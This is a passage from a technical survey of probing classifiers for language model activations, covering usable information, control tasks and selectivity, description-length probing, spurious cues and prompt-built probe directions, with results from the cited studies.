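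The negative estimates show that part of the loss comes from the probe. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits for the probe on BERT's activations and 0.23 for the probe on fastText vectors. If the activation identifies the word, as the lossless argument implies, the state's share of BERT's loss cannot exceed 0.23 bits. Apart from sampling error, the probe must then account for at least 0.13 of the 0.36 bits, even after a search over 50 probes. Pimentel and colleagues also attribute the negative estimates to a larger divergence for BERT than for the simpler vectors.

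Selectivity, which compares a probe's score on the real labels with its score on random ones, looks like a different kind of measure. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that it has the same weakness. If selectivity is a difference between losses instead of accuracies, both measures take the form

estimate = information − (D_real − D_control) + constant

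For the gain, "information" is the true gain and the constant is zero. For selectivity, "information" is I(Z; h). D_real and D_control are the probe's divergences on the real task and the control, and neither is observable. They cancel if the probe fits both tasks equally well, but if it falls short by 0.3 bits on the real task and 0.1 bits on the control, the estimate is 0.2 bits too low.

The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activation. This assumption fails for control tasks in which each word keeps one random label, because an activation that identifies the word also determines its label. The formula still holds with a different constant, but the entire loss on the control task is then due to the probe.

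Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two measures across more than 10,000 probe configurations on part of speech in English, French and Spanish. The rank correlation between selectivity, measured by accuracy, and gain, measured by loss, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this good because switching between accuracy and loss within a single measure gave correlations just as low, and they conclude that the two measures "highly agree". Belinkov's review likewise calls them almost equivalent in theory and in practice. The experimental support is weaker than these conclusions suggest, because a researcher who knew a probe's rank on selectivity would learn very little about its rank on gain.

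### Usable information

The lossless argument depends on a decoder with unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption and measure information relative to a chosen set of decoders. They call the set a predictive family, V, and allow any family whose members can ignore the input if that helps. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve:

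H_V(Z | h) = lowest E[−log q(Z | h)] over q in V

The usable information is the amount by which the activation reduces the family's loss:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

H_V(Z) is the lowest loss that the probe family V can reach without the activation. When V contains every possible function, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. In the XOR example, the usable information is zero for linear probes and 1 bit for probes with a suitable hidden layer.

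Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original for anyone with unlimited computing power but tells a reader who cannot break the code almost nothing. Decrypting it creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Similarly, BERT's middle layers cannot contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself, but they can make part of speech easier to read, and usable information increases when they do.

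The definition also divides the loss more finely, into three parts:

| Part of the loss | Meaning | XOR state, poorly trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| H(Z | h) | The state lacks the information | 0 bits |
| H_V(Z | h) − H(Z | h) | The state has it, but no probe in the family can extract it | 1 bit |
| Loss − H_V(Z | h) | This probe is worse than the best in its family | For example, 0.1 bits |

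The loss in the bottom row always comes from the probe. Whether the loss in the middle row does too depends on the network's later layers. If they can only compute weighted sums, they can't use the XOR code either, and repairing the probe wouldn't remove the network's difficulty. If they include a nonlinear layer, the linear probe may have been the wrong instrument. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) therefore recommends giving a probe the same architecture as the component whose access to the information is being tested, much as Harding requires of probes that stand in for the later layers. Such a probe shows what the component could extract, but not what it does extract with its current weights.

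A larger family of probes can be a worse choice when labelled examples are limited. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information, and the bound is looser for more complex families. It typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias in six language models and found that nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones at the sample sizes typical of an audit. This finding qualifies the advice to use the most complex probe available. Extra capacity lowers the best loss the family could reach, but with little data the trained probe may end up further from it.

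Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, combined usable information with the idea behind control functions. They measure how much a probe gains from the activation when it already has a baseline, such as the word's fixed vector. The true gain can't be negative, because the probe can ignore the activation. With this method, they found that part of speech remained accessible in deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested. This helps a researcher choose which layer to probe for "waltzes", but even a well-chosen layer can misrepresent a particular word.

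### Averages and single inputs

All of these quantities are averages over inputs, so they don't show how the loss differs from one input to another. In the example with 10% of labels flipped, H(Z | h) is 0.47 bits whichever inputs have the flipped labels. If "waltzes" is one of them, the best possible probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.1 and loses 3.3 bits on that word, compared with 0.15 bits on a word whose label the state stores correctly.

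One could try to divide the loss on a single input in the same way:

−log q(z | h) = −log p(z | h) + log [p(z | h) / q(z | h)]

Here z is the true label. The term with the ratio can be negative for a single input, because an overconfident probe that guesses right gives z more probability than p(z | h). A lossless state causes a worse problem, because only one sentence produces the activation at "waltzes". The word is a noun in that sentence, so p(noun | h) = 1 and the state's term is zero. The formula then attributes the entire loss to the probe, even if every later layer treats the word as a verb.

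Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a score for individual inputs that avoids p altogether. Applied to a probe, it compares two members of the same family, q, which sees the activation, and q₀, which does not:

PVI = log₂ q(z | h) − log₂ q₀(z)

PVI stands for pointwise V-information, and its average over inputs is the usable information. Suppose 60% of the words in the data are nouns and the rest are verbs. If the probe gives the correct label, "noun", a probability of 0.05 at "waltzes", the PVI is log₂ 0.05 − log₂ 0.6, or about −3.6 bits, which means the probe would have done better on this word without the activation.

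Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated such scores for BERT itself, after training it to judge sentences from CoLA, the collection of grammar judgements that includes the "waltzes" sentence. "Wash you!" had one of the lowest scores, −4.6 bits. Its label, "ungrammatical", is surely right, so the model failed. Other very low scores came from sentences that people had labelled wrongly. The score also depends on the model family and the dataset, so the same review, "That was great!", can score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews. The score at "waltzes" would be −3.6 bits whether BERT's state marked a verb and the probe followed it, or the state marked a noun and the probe misread it.

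## Control tasks and selectivity

Another way to find the source of an error is to measure how much the probe can do on its own. If it can learn labels unrelated to grammar, its success with parts of speech is weaker evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) turned this idea into a standard experiment in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

### How to build a control task

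A control task keeps the activations and the set of possible labels from the real task, but the researcher assigns a random label to each word type, meaning a distinct word form such as "waltzes". Every occurrence of that word type gets the same label, whatever the sentence. Hewitt and Liang sampled labels according to the frequencies of the 45 part-of-speech tags in their data, so each label was about as common in the control task as in the real one.

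With only three possible labels, a draw might look like this:

| Word | Real label in "The waltzes ended" | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| waltzes | noun | determiner |
| ended | verb | verb |

"Ended" received its real label by chance. In "Anna waltzes", the real label of "waltzes" changes to "verb", but its control label is still "determiner". To do well on the control task, a probe has to identify the word behind each activation, then output the label it learned for that word in training. Recognising nouns doesn't help, because nouns are no more likely to share a control label with each other than with other words.

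Control accuracy also has a ceiling, because a probe cannot memorise the random label of a word that is missing from its training data. The ceiling is the share of test tokens whose word types occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 95 of 100 test tokens are words from the training data and there are three equally likely labels, the ceiling is (95 + 5 × 1/3) / 100, or about 96.7%.

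Selectivity is the gap between real and control accuracy, so a selective probe labels parts of speech well and memorises arbitrary word labels badly.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edges, a task in which the probe picks out the word that each word grammatically depends on. In "John danced waltzes", for example, "waltzes" depends on "danced". The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, which make it point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

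### What probes on ELMo could memorise

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers of recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word in both directions. They trained their probes on about 40,000 hand-labelled sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English. On ELMo's first layer, probes with default settings gave these accuracies, in per cent:

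| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

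A bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words. (The paper's running text gives its selectivity as 16.7, which its table of results lists for the same probe trained with dropout.)

Adding a hidden layer to the part-of-speech probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so nearly all of the extra capacity was useful only for memorising. The linear probe also memorised the random labels of about seven tokens in ten. Each activation has 1,024 numbers and there are 45 possible labels, which gives the linear probe roughly 46,000 weights for storing what it memorises.

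Selectivity for dependency edges may be negative even if the probe reads a lot of syntax from the activations. The three control rules are simple, while finding the right word in a real sentence can be hard, so the probe may score higher on the control. Selectivity is easier to interpret when comparing probes on one task than when comparing tasks.

### Which limits on capacity worked

Hewitt and Liang then tried six ways of restricting the probes. Four of them produced probes with high accuracy and better selectivity, though only at some settings:

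- **Smaller hidden layers.** Cutting the hidden layer of the part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, and real accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 97.2.
- **Lower rank.** Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which forces it to work from 10 weighted sums of the activation, raised selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 with a loss of 0.2 points of accuracy.
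- **Less training data.** Using a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences helped on part of speech, which takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. On dependency edges it cost too much real accuracy.
- **Weight decay.** A penalty on large weights raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer dependency probe from −0.7 to 6.2, and lowered its accuracy from 92.3 to 90.5.

The other two ways of restraining probes were dropout and early stopping. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It improved the linear and bilinear probes, but the selectivity of the part-of-speech probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Early stopping hardly changed selectivity on part of speech but helped the multi-layer probes on dependency edges.

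Researchers normally use such methods to stop a model from doing well on its training data and badly on new data, but that isn't the problem here. The held-out sentences contain mostly the same words as the training sentences, so a probe that has memorised a label for each word does well on both. Held-out accuracy can't expose this memorising, so a separate control is needed.

### Two layers in opposite orders

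Earlier studies had found that probes label parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but the second layer has higher selectivity. The table includes an untrained baseline, which passes ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights.

| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
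|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to tell which word an activation came from in the first layer because that layer is closer to the word vectors. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so a probe could score well by using it without reading any part-of-speech state. They describe the second layer as more selective across all probes and both tasks, but in their figures the bilinear probe was more selective on the first layer for dependency edges (6.7 versus 6.2).

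They don't show which layer represents part of speech better, and selectivity alone can't show this either. If a layer lost information about word identity but kept the same information about part of speech, its selectivity would rise. The second layer may still be the better place to read the part of speech of "waltzes", because the probe there is less able to rely on having memorized the word.

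### What selectivity adds to a wrong reading

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, report that giving every word its most frequent tag from the training data is right 89.9% of the time. Nearly all of this method's errors are on unfamiliar words and on words used in a less common role. A probe that relies on memory makes the same kind of mistake. If "waltzes" occurs mostly as a verb in the probe's training data, a memorising probe will label it a verb in "John danced waltzes across the room", where it is a noun, regardless of BERT's state.

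A selective probe is less able to do this. Its correct readings are therefore better evidence about the state, and its wrong readings are too, to a lesser degree. The four cases from the first section show the limits of this benefit. The second case appears twice here because a probe can misread a correct state in two ways.

| State the network relies on | Probe's output | How the probe could be responsible | Effect of high selectivity |
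|---|---|---|---|
| Right: noun | Noun | It remembers "waltzes" as a noun | Makes this less likely |
| Right: noun | Verb | It remembers "waltzes" as a verb | Makes this less likely |
| Right: noun | Verb | It is too weak to read the state's code | Doesn't make this less likely |
| Wrong: verb | Verb | It remembers "waltzes" as a verb, and the state happens to agree | Makes this less likely |
| Wrong: verb | Noun | It works out "noun" from the word and its neighbours | Makes this less likely only if the calculation depends on memorised words |

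The third row is the serious gap, because the limits that raise selectivity also make a probe weaker. Imagine a state that marks unambiguous words with a single number and ambiguous words, one token in ten, with the two-number code from the first section. A linear probe reads the unambiguous words correctly and can only guess at the others, so its accuracy is 95%. A small nonlinear probe reads everything. Suppose their control accuracies are 65% and 85%:

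| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95 | 65 | 30 |
| Small nonlinear | 100 | 85 | 15 |

A researcher who chose by selectivity would pick the linear probe. All of its wrong readings would come from the probe, not the network, and would occur on ambiguous words such as "waltzes".

Errors that Hewitt and Liang found in real probes suggest that both simple and flexible probes can mislead. They compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The linear probes more often took adjectives for nouns, as with "rental" in "rental equipment". The probes with a hidden layer got these right, either because they could read a distinction in the state that the linear probes missed or because they computed it themselves. But they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank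 has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang think that the more flexible probes picked up separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them. If so, these errors came from the probe, and the more selective linear probe was more trustworthy here. They did not test this explanation.

Since selectivity is an average, it doesn't show whether the probe's reading at "waltzes" came from memorisation. If "waltzes" never occurs in the probe's training data, the probe cannot have memorised a label for it. If it does occur, the researcher can train the same kind of probe on several control tasks and test whether it recalls the word's random label in new sentences each time. If it doesn't, memorisation is an unlikely source of the "verb" reading. Neither check rules out that the probe relied on a cue "waltzes" shares with other words, such as its ending.

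### Untrained networks as a baseline

Researchers can also keep the labels and replace the network. Zhang and Bowman compared trained recurrent networks with one that had random weights, using probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. The figures below are the probes' part-of-speech accuracies on each network's first layer.

| Source of the reading | All probe training data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
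| Trained two-way language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Untrained network | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

With all the training data, a probe on the untrained network came within three points of one on the trained network. With 1% of the data, about 400 sentences, it did worse than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman proposed that the untrained states preserve the identities of neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single state, and the probes on the untrained network beat those on every trained network.

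So a probe can reach almost 94% accuracy on a network that has learned nothing about parts of speech. To investigate a single error, a researcher could train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of BERT and apply it to the "waltzes" sentence. If it also outputs "verb", the words and the probe's training labels are enough to produce the error, which weakens the case that the trained BERT misrepresents the word. If only the probe on the trained network outputs "verb", the difference comes from training, which could have made BERT falsely mark "waltzes" as a verb or lose word information that the probe would otherwise have used.

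### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for settings that made their probes selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also accounts for the probe's complexity. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because Alice only has to correct its uncertain or mistaken predictions. But Bob needs the probe as well, so the total includes the bits needed to communicate it.

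Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The variational code adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels:

length = D(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The expectation is over weights θ drawn from β, and the sum is the probe's usual loss over all labels y and activations h. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to send.

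In the online code, Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe. She and Bob then each train the same probe on that block, so she never sends the weights. Alice encodes the next block with the probe, and Bob decodes it the same way. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the data run out. If the probe learns the task from few examples, the later blocks take few bits.

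On Hewitt and Liang's data, with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the two codes gave similar results. The variational lengths, in thousands of bits, were:

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Code for real labels | Code for control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

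At layer 0, the probe does better on random labels than on real ones, so its selectivity is negative. This is because a word vector without context can't show whether "waltzes" is a noun in a given sentence, but it is all the probe needs to look up a random label. The code is still shorter for the real task, because the lookup takes a larger probe. Training with the variational code also prunes unneeded units. On layer 1, the probe for real labels kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260.

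Description length and accuracy both rank layer 1 ahead of layer 2, while selectivity ranks layer 2 ahead. Subtracting the code length for the real labels from the code length for the control labels also puts layer 2 ahead, with a difference of 509 against 385 for layer 1. The rankings therefore disagree because the control task is harder to learn from layer 2, even though the real labels are slightly easier to learn from layer 1.

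Description length is also more stable than accuracy. Over ten probe settings at layer 0, Voita and Titov found that accuracy favoured the wrong task in eight, while description length never did. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length. In a larger set of experiments, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% for a randomised version, but the online code was about 50% longer for the randomised version.

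According to Barez and colleagues, this method measures how easily a property can be extracted instead of whether it can be extracted at all. The easier the extraction, the less work the probe has to do. However, a long code is as ambiguous as low accuracy, because the cause could be either the state or the probe. Barez and colleagues also advise particular caution when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds.

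### When the activations help with random labels

Control tasks assume that the activations contain nothing about random labels, so any success on them comes from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenged that assumption after getting contradictory results from their own probe. They had the language model GPT-2 output the label itself, instead of training a classifier on its activations. They put a sentence and the word to be labeled into the prompt, kept GPT-2's weights fixed, and trained 200 vectors to go in front of the prompt as a kind of instruction.

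They compared this prompt-based probe with a linear probe and one with hidden layers, on the trained model and on a copy with all its weights reset at random. Accuracies on part of speech were:

| Probe | Trained: real | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
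| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompt-based probe has the worst selectivity of the three, which makes it look like a memoriser. But it is the best of the three when judged on the random network, where it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most frequent tag. This suggests that the probe learns almost nothing by itself.

Li and colleagues reasoned that if control accuracy came from the probe alone, it should be about the same whatever activations the probe receives. But it fell for all three probes on the random network, so it also depends on the activations. A likely reason is that trained activations make it easier to identify the word, which is the first step of the control task. If so, control accuracy reflects both how well the probe memorises and how easily the word can be identified from the activations. The drop doesn't mean that GPT-2 encodes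 the random labels, which did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

Hewitt and Liang had already used the second of these to explain the difference between ELMo's layers. But their results on untrained networks point the other way. Their linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7% on the untrained baseline, higher than on either trained ELMo layer. Their baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only what came after, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Bowman's network was random throughout and its probes still did well. Network design and the amount of probe training probably matter too, so a baseline measured on one network is a poor guide to another.

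Low selectivity, then, is not enough to blame the probe for a wrong reading at "waltzes". The prompt-based probe is harder to interpret because its trained vectors alter GPT-2's activations as the model runs, which Li and colleagues discuss as a possible reason for its success. If this probe output "verb" for "waltzes", the error could lie in the state GPT-2 normally forms, in the change the added vectors made, or in the later layers that turned the result into a label.

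### Controls for shortcuts other than the word

A control task is useful only if it offers the probe the same shortcut as the real task. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict, among other things, whether two countries share a border, and built their control by shuffling the answers at random. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance for a yes-or-no question. The shuffled labels gave the probes nothing that carried over to the test pairs, so the selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 show how far accuracy on the real task was above chance, not how much the probes could have memorised.

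Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed their controls to address a specific suspicion. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. For each token of the chain, they copied the activation into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes learned to predict this label from the activation on 25 reasoning tasks, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

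Earlier positions in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating how far along the chain an activation is, without detecting anything about its usefulness. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes for each task:

- **One random label per position.** All activations at the same position share a label, as all occurrences of a word do in the original design. Only a probe that recovers the position can solve this task.
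- **Real labels shuffled within each position.** Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer belong to the right questions. A probe can only learn how often each position succeeds.

They scored the probes by how well they ranked recovering activations above failed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages over the 25 tasks were:

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
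|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real, shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probes can partly decode an activation's position in the chain, but success rates by position account for little of the real probe's score. The real probe scored higher than the shuffled control on all 25 tasks for both models. The shuffled control can also help explain a single wrong reading. For example, if the real probe labels a failed activation near the start "recovering" and the control probe also gives that activation a high score, position alone could explain the error.

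The probe's weakest result was 0.52, for Qwen on the Causal Judgement task. Its selectivity was −0.02 against the random labels and 0.04 against the shuffled ones. The activations still seem to contain relevant information, because Qwen's accuracy rose from 56% to 86% when Mehrafarin and Konstas combined each question's recovering and failed activations into a direction and turned the direct-answer state towards it. They suggest that the two classes may be harder to separate with a linear probe on this task than on others.

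This could happen because the task has yes-or-no answers. An activation that pushes the model towards "yes" recovers the answer when "yes" is correct and fails when "no" is correct. The label then depends on whether the answer the activation favours matches the correct one, much like the two-number code that no linear probe can read. If the activation also encodes which answer is correct, a nonlinear probe could predict the label, and the linear probe was too weak. If it doesn't, no probe could predict the label from the activation, and the 86% reflects the correct answers that the researchers used to sort the activations. In either case, the linear probe's selectivity would be near zero.

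## Errors from the probe's training data, labels and layer

A probe that can't memorise random labels can still learn a misleading rule from real ones, such as treating the ending "-es" as a sign of a verb. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the problem because the rule also works on new words, and selectivity won't because control tasks measure only how well a probe memorises. The researcher also chooses which property the labels represent and which activations the probe reads, and a poor choice of either can make the probe misread a correct internal state.

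### Two scores with the same ranking

*Decodability Is Not Validity* begins with a case small enough to check by hand. Let T be the target, which is 1 for a restaurant review that praises the service and 0 for one that criticises it. Let N be the nuisance, which is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it criticises it. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the scores are:

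| Review | T | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.6 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

Both probes score every good-service review above every bad-service one, so both have an AUROC of 1. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. With a cut-off at 0.8, the second probe also classifies every review correctly, but its score changes when only the food changes.

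The difference matters when readings are noisy. Suppose the activation for a review with bad service and good food gives 0.3 for T instead of 0. The first probe, whose cut-off is 0.5, still outputs "bad service". The second computes 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, which is above its cut-off, so it outputs "good service".

### How far the food moves the service score

*Decodability Is Not Validity* measures this in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four pairs of target and nuisance. For each pair it trains 70 ordinary linear probes, which differ in layer and fitting method, and controls how often the target and nuisance occur together in the training data. In the most correlated version, 90% of the good-service reviews also praise the food and 90% of the bad-service reviews criticise it.

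The study then edits the test texts so that only the nuisance changes. People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Two language models judged each pair of texts, and the study kept an edit only if both accepted it. The effect of the edits on a probe is

shift = (average change in score after the edits) / (average score gap between the two target classes)

A shift of 0 means that changing the nuisance has no net effect on the score, and a shift of 1 means that it moves the score as far as changing the target would. The ranges below cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

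| Target | Nuisance | Edits kept | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 41% of 210 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | 93% of 1,561 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 58% of 1,427 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 68% of 1,083 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

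If the average bad-service review scores 0 and the average good-service review scores 1, a shift of 0.54 moves an average bad-service review past the midpoint. Rewriting only the sentences about food could therefore make an accurate probe misread the service. Placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06.

Testing the probes on their own target would not have identified the bad ones. In the restaurant setting, all the near-best probes responded about as strongly as they should to edits that changed the service (0.84 to 1.19 of the gap), but their responses to food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. A probe's AUROC did not reliably predict its shift either, with a rank correlation that ranged from −0.61 in one setting to +0.38 in another.

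For example, in a supplementary test on online comments with 90% correlation in the training data, the near-best probes for toxicity tended to score harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

### Whether the shift comes from the probe

Editing what a review says about the food changes the network's activations, so a change in the service probe's score could come from the probe or from the network. The network's own representation of the service may depend on the food. Retraining the probes on different data separates the two explanations, because the network stays the same.

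When the target and nuisance were uncorrelated in the training data, the net shift mostly disappeared. It stayed within 0.08 of zero for biographies and both kinds of product review, and fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurants in Qwen. The product-review probes had also learned an association from their training data that hardly exists in natural reviews. In natural reviews, negation words occur more often in negative reviews than in positive ones (64% against 30%), while first-person words are about equally common in both. Yet after training with the same artificial correlation, the median shift was larger for first-person words (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06).

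In the restaurant setting, food still affected service scores even after uncorrelated training. For the median probe on Qwen, a food edit moved a review's service score by an average of 0.25 of the gap, sometimes up and sometimes down, although the net shift was only 0.07. The direction that separates good from bad service in the activations lies close to the one that separates good from bad food, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83, where 1 would mean the same direction. Better training data may not remove this overlap, because it is a feature of the activations. If the later layers also read service along a direction that picks up food, the network has the same problem as the probe. The study doesn't test this, since it measures only what a score tracks in the text.

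*Decodability Is Not Validity* also tries removing the nuisance. It calculates how the activations differ between good-food and bad-food reviews with the same opinion of the service, deletes those directions, and trains a probe on what is left. This cut Qwen's shift from 0.22 to 0.07 for biographies and from 0.17 to 0.07 for first-person words, with no loss of AUROC beyond the margin. A researcher can also choose among probes by their AUROC on development examples that break the correlation, such as reviews that praise the service but criticize the food. In the restaurant setting, that rule chose a probe with the food directions erased, which lowered Qwen's shift from 0.69 to 0.34 and AUROC by 0.007.

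The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because the two judges often disagreed about which edits were acceptable, and only 86 restaurant edits were kept. The study also used the test data to pick the best probe in each setting, so it treats its claims of equivalence as descriptive. Its comparisons between selection rules are more reliable because they used separate development data.

### Why a probe uses a cue it doesn't need

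Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use the nuisance even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty on its weights approaches the maximum-margin solution if training continues long enough on separable data.

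Suppose an activation contains a marker, positive for verbs and negative for nouns, and a second number that is 1 for words ending in "-es" and −1 for other words. The training data have four kinds of word:

| Training word | Marker | Ending | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly marked verb with "-es" | 1 | 1 | Verb |
| Strongly marked verb without it | 3 | −1 | Verb |
| Weakly marked noun without it | −1 | −1 | Noun |
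| Strongly marked noun with it | −3 | 1 | Noun |

A probe that uses only the marker classifies every example correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights the marker and the ending equally is also correct on every example, and its margin is (1 + 1)/√2 = (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41. Margin maximisation therefore selects the probe that uses the ending, even though it is no more accurate. Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the extra cue separates the examples closest to the clean probe's boundary.

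Now let "waltzes" be a noun with a marker of −0.5 and an ending of 1. The marker-only probe scores it −0.5 and outputs "noun". The equal-weight probe scores it (−0.5 + 1)/√2 ≈ 0.35 and outputs "verb". The state was right, but the equal-weight probe misread it despite its perfect training accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues also propose a score for this kind of reliance. It uses a minority group, the examples that go against the correlation, and a clean probe trained on data in which the cue never varies:

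spuriousness = |1 − (probe's accuracy on the minority group) / (clean probe's accuracy on the minority group)|

If the probe gets 60% of the minority group right and the clean probe gets 90%, the score is one third. A clean probe can also help explain a single reading. A researcher could train one only on words ending in "-es", so that the ending can't help it tell nouns from verbs, and apply it to "waltzes". If it outputs "noun" where the original probe gave "verb", the ending probably caused the error. Because the clean probe has fewer examples to learn from, it should first match the original probe on words that follow the usual pattern.

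### When prompts take the place of labelled data

Researchers often build a probe from two sets of prompts instead of fitting it to labelled examples. They subtract the average activation on one set from the average on the other and use the difference as a direction. An input's score is the dot product of its activation and that direction. The method doesn't specify how to word the prompts.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much prompt wording matters for probes of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Across ten models, two probe directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs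 had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

If activations were spread evenly in all directions around the cut-off, two probes whose directions are 68 degrees apart would agree on about 62% of inputs (1 − 68/180), compared with 50% for two unrelated probes. Real activations are not spread so evenly, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The wording also changed whether the probe's score appeared to rise or fall with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and score was +0.94 with one description of ordinary use and −0.82 with another, though the description of the test stayed the same. Noël attributes only 0.8% of the variance in the score to the model. That estimate is based on four models and on wordings written for the experiment. It concerns the measurement method and doesn't show whether models represent being tested.

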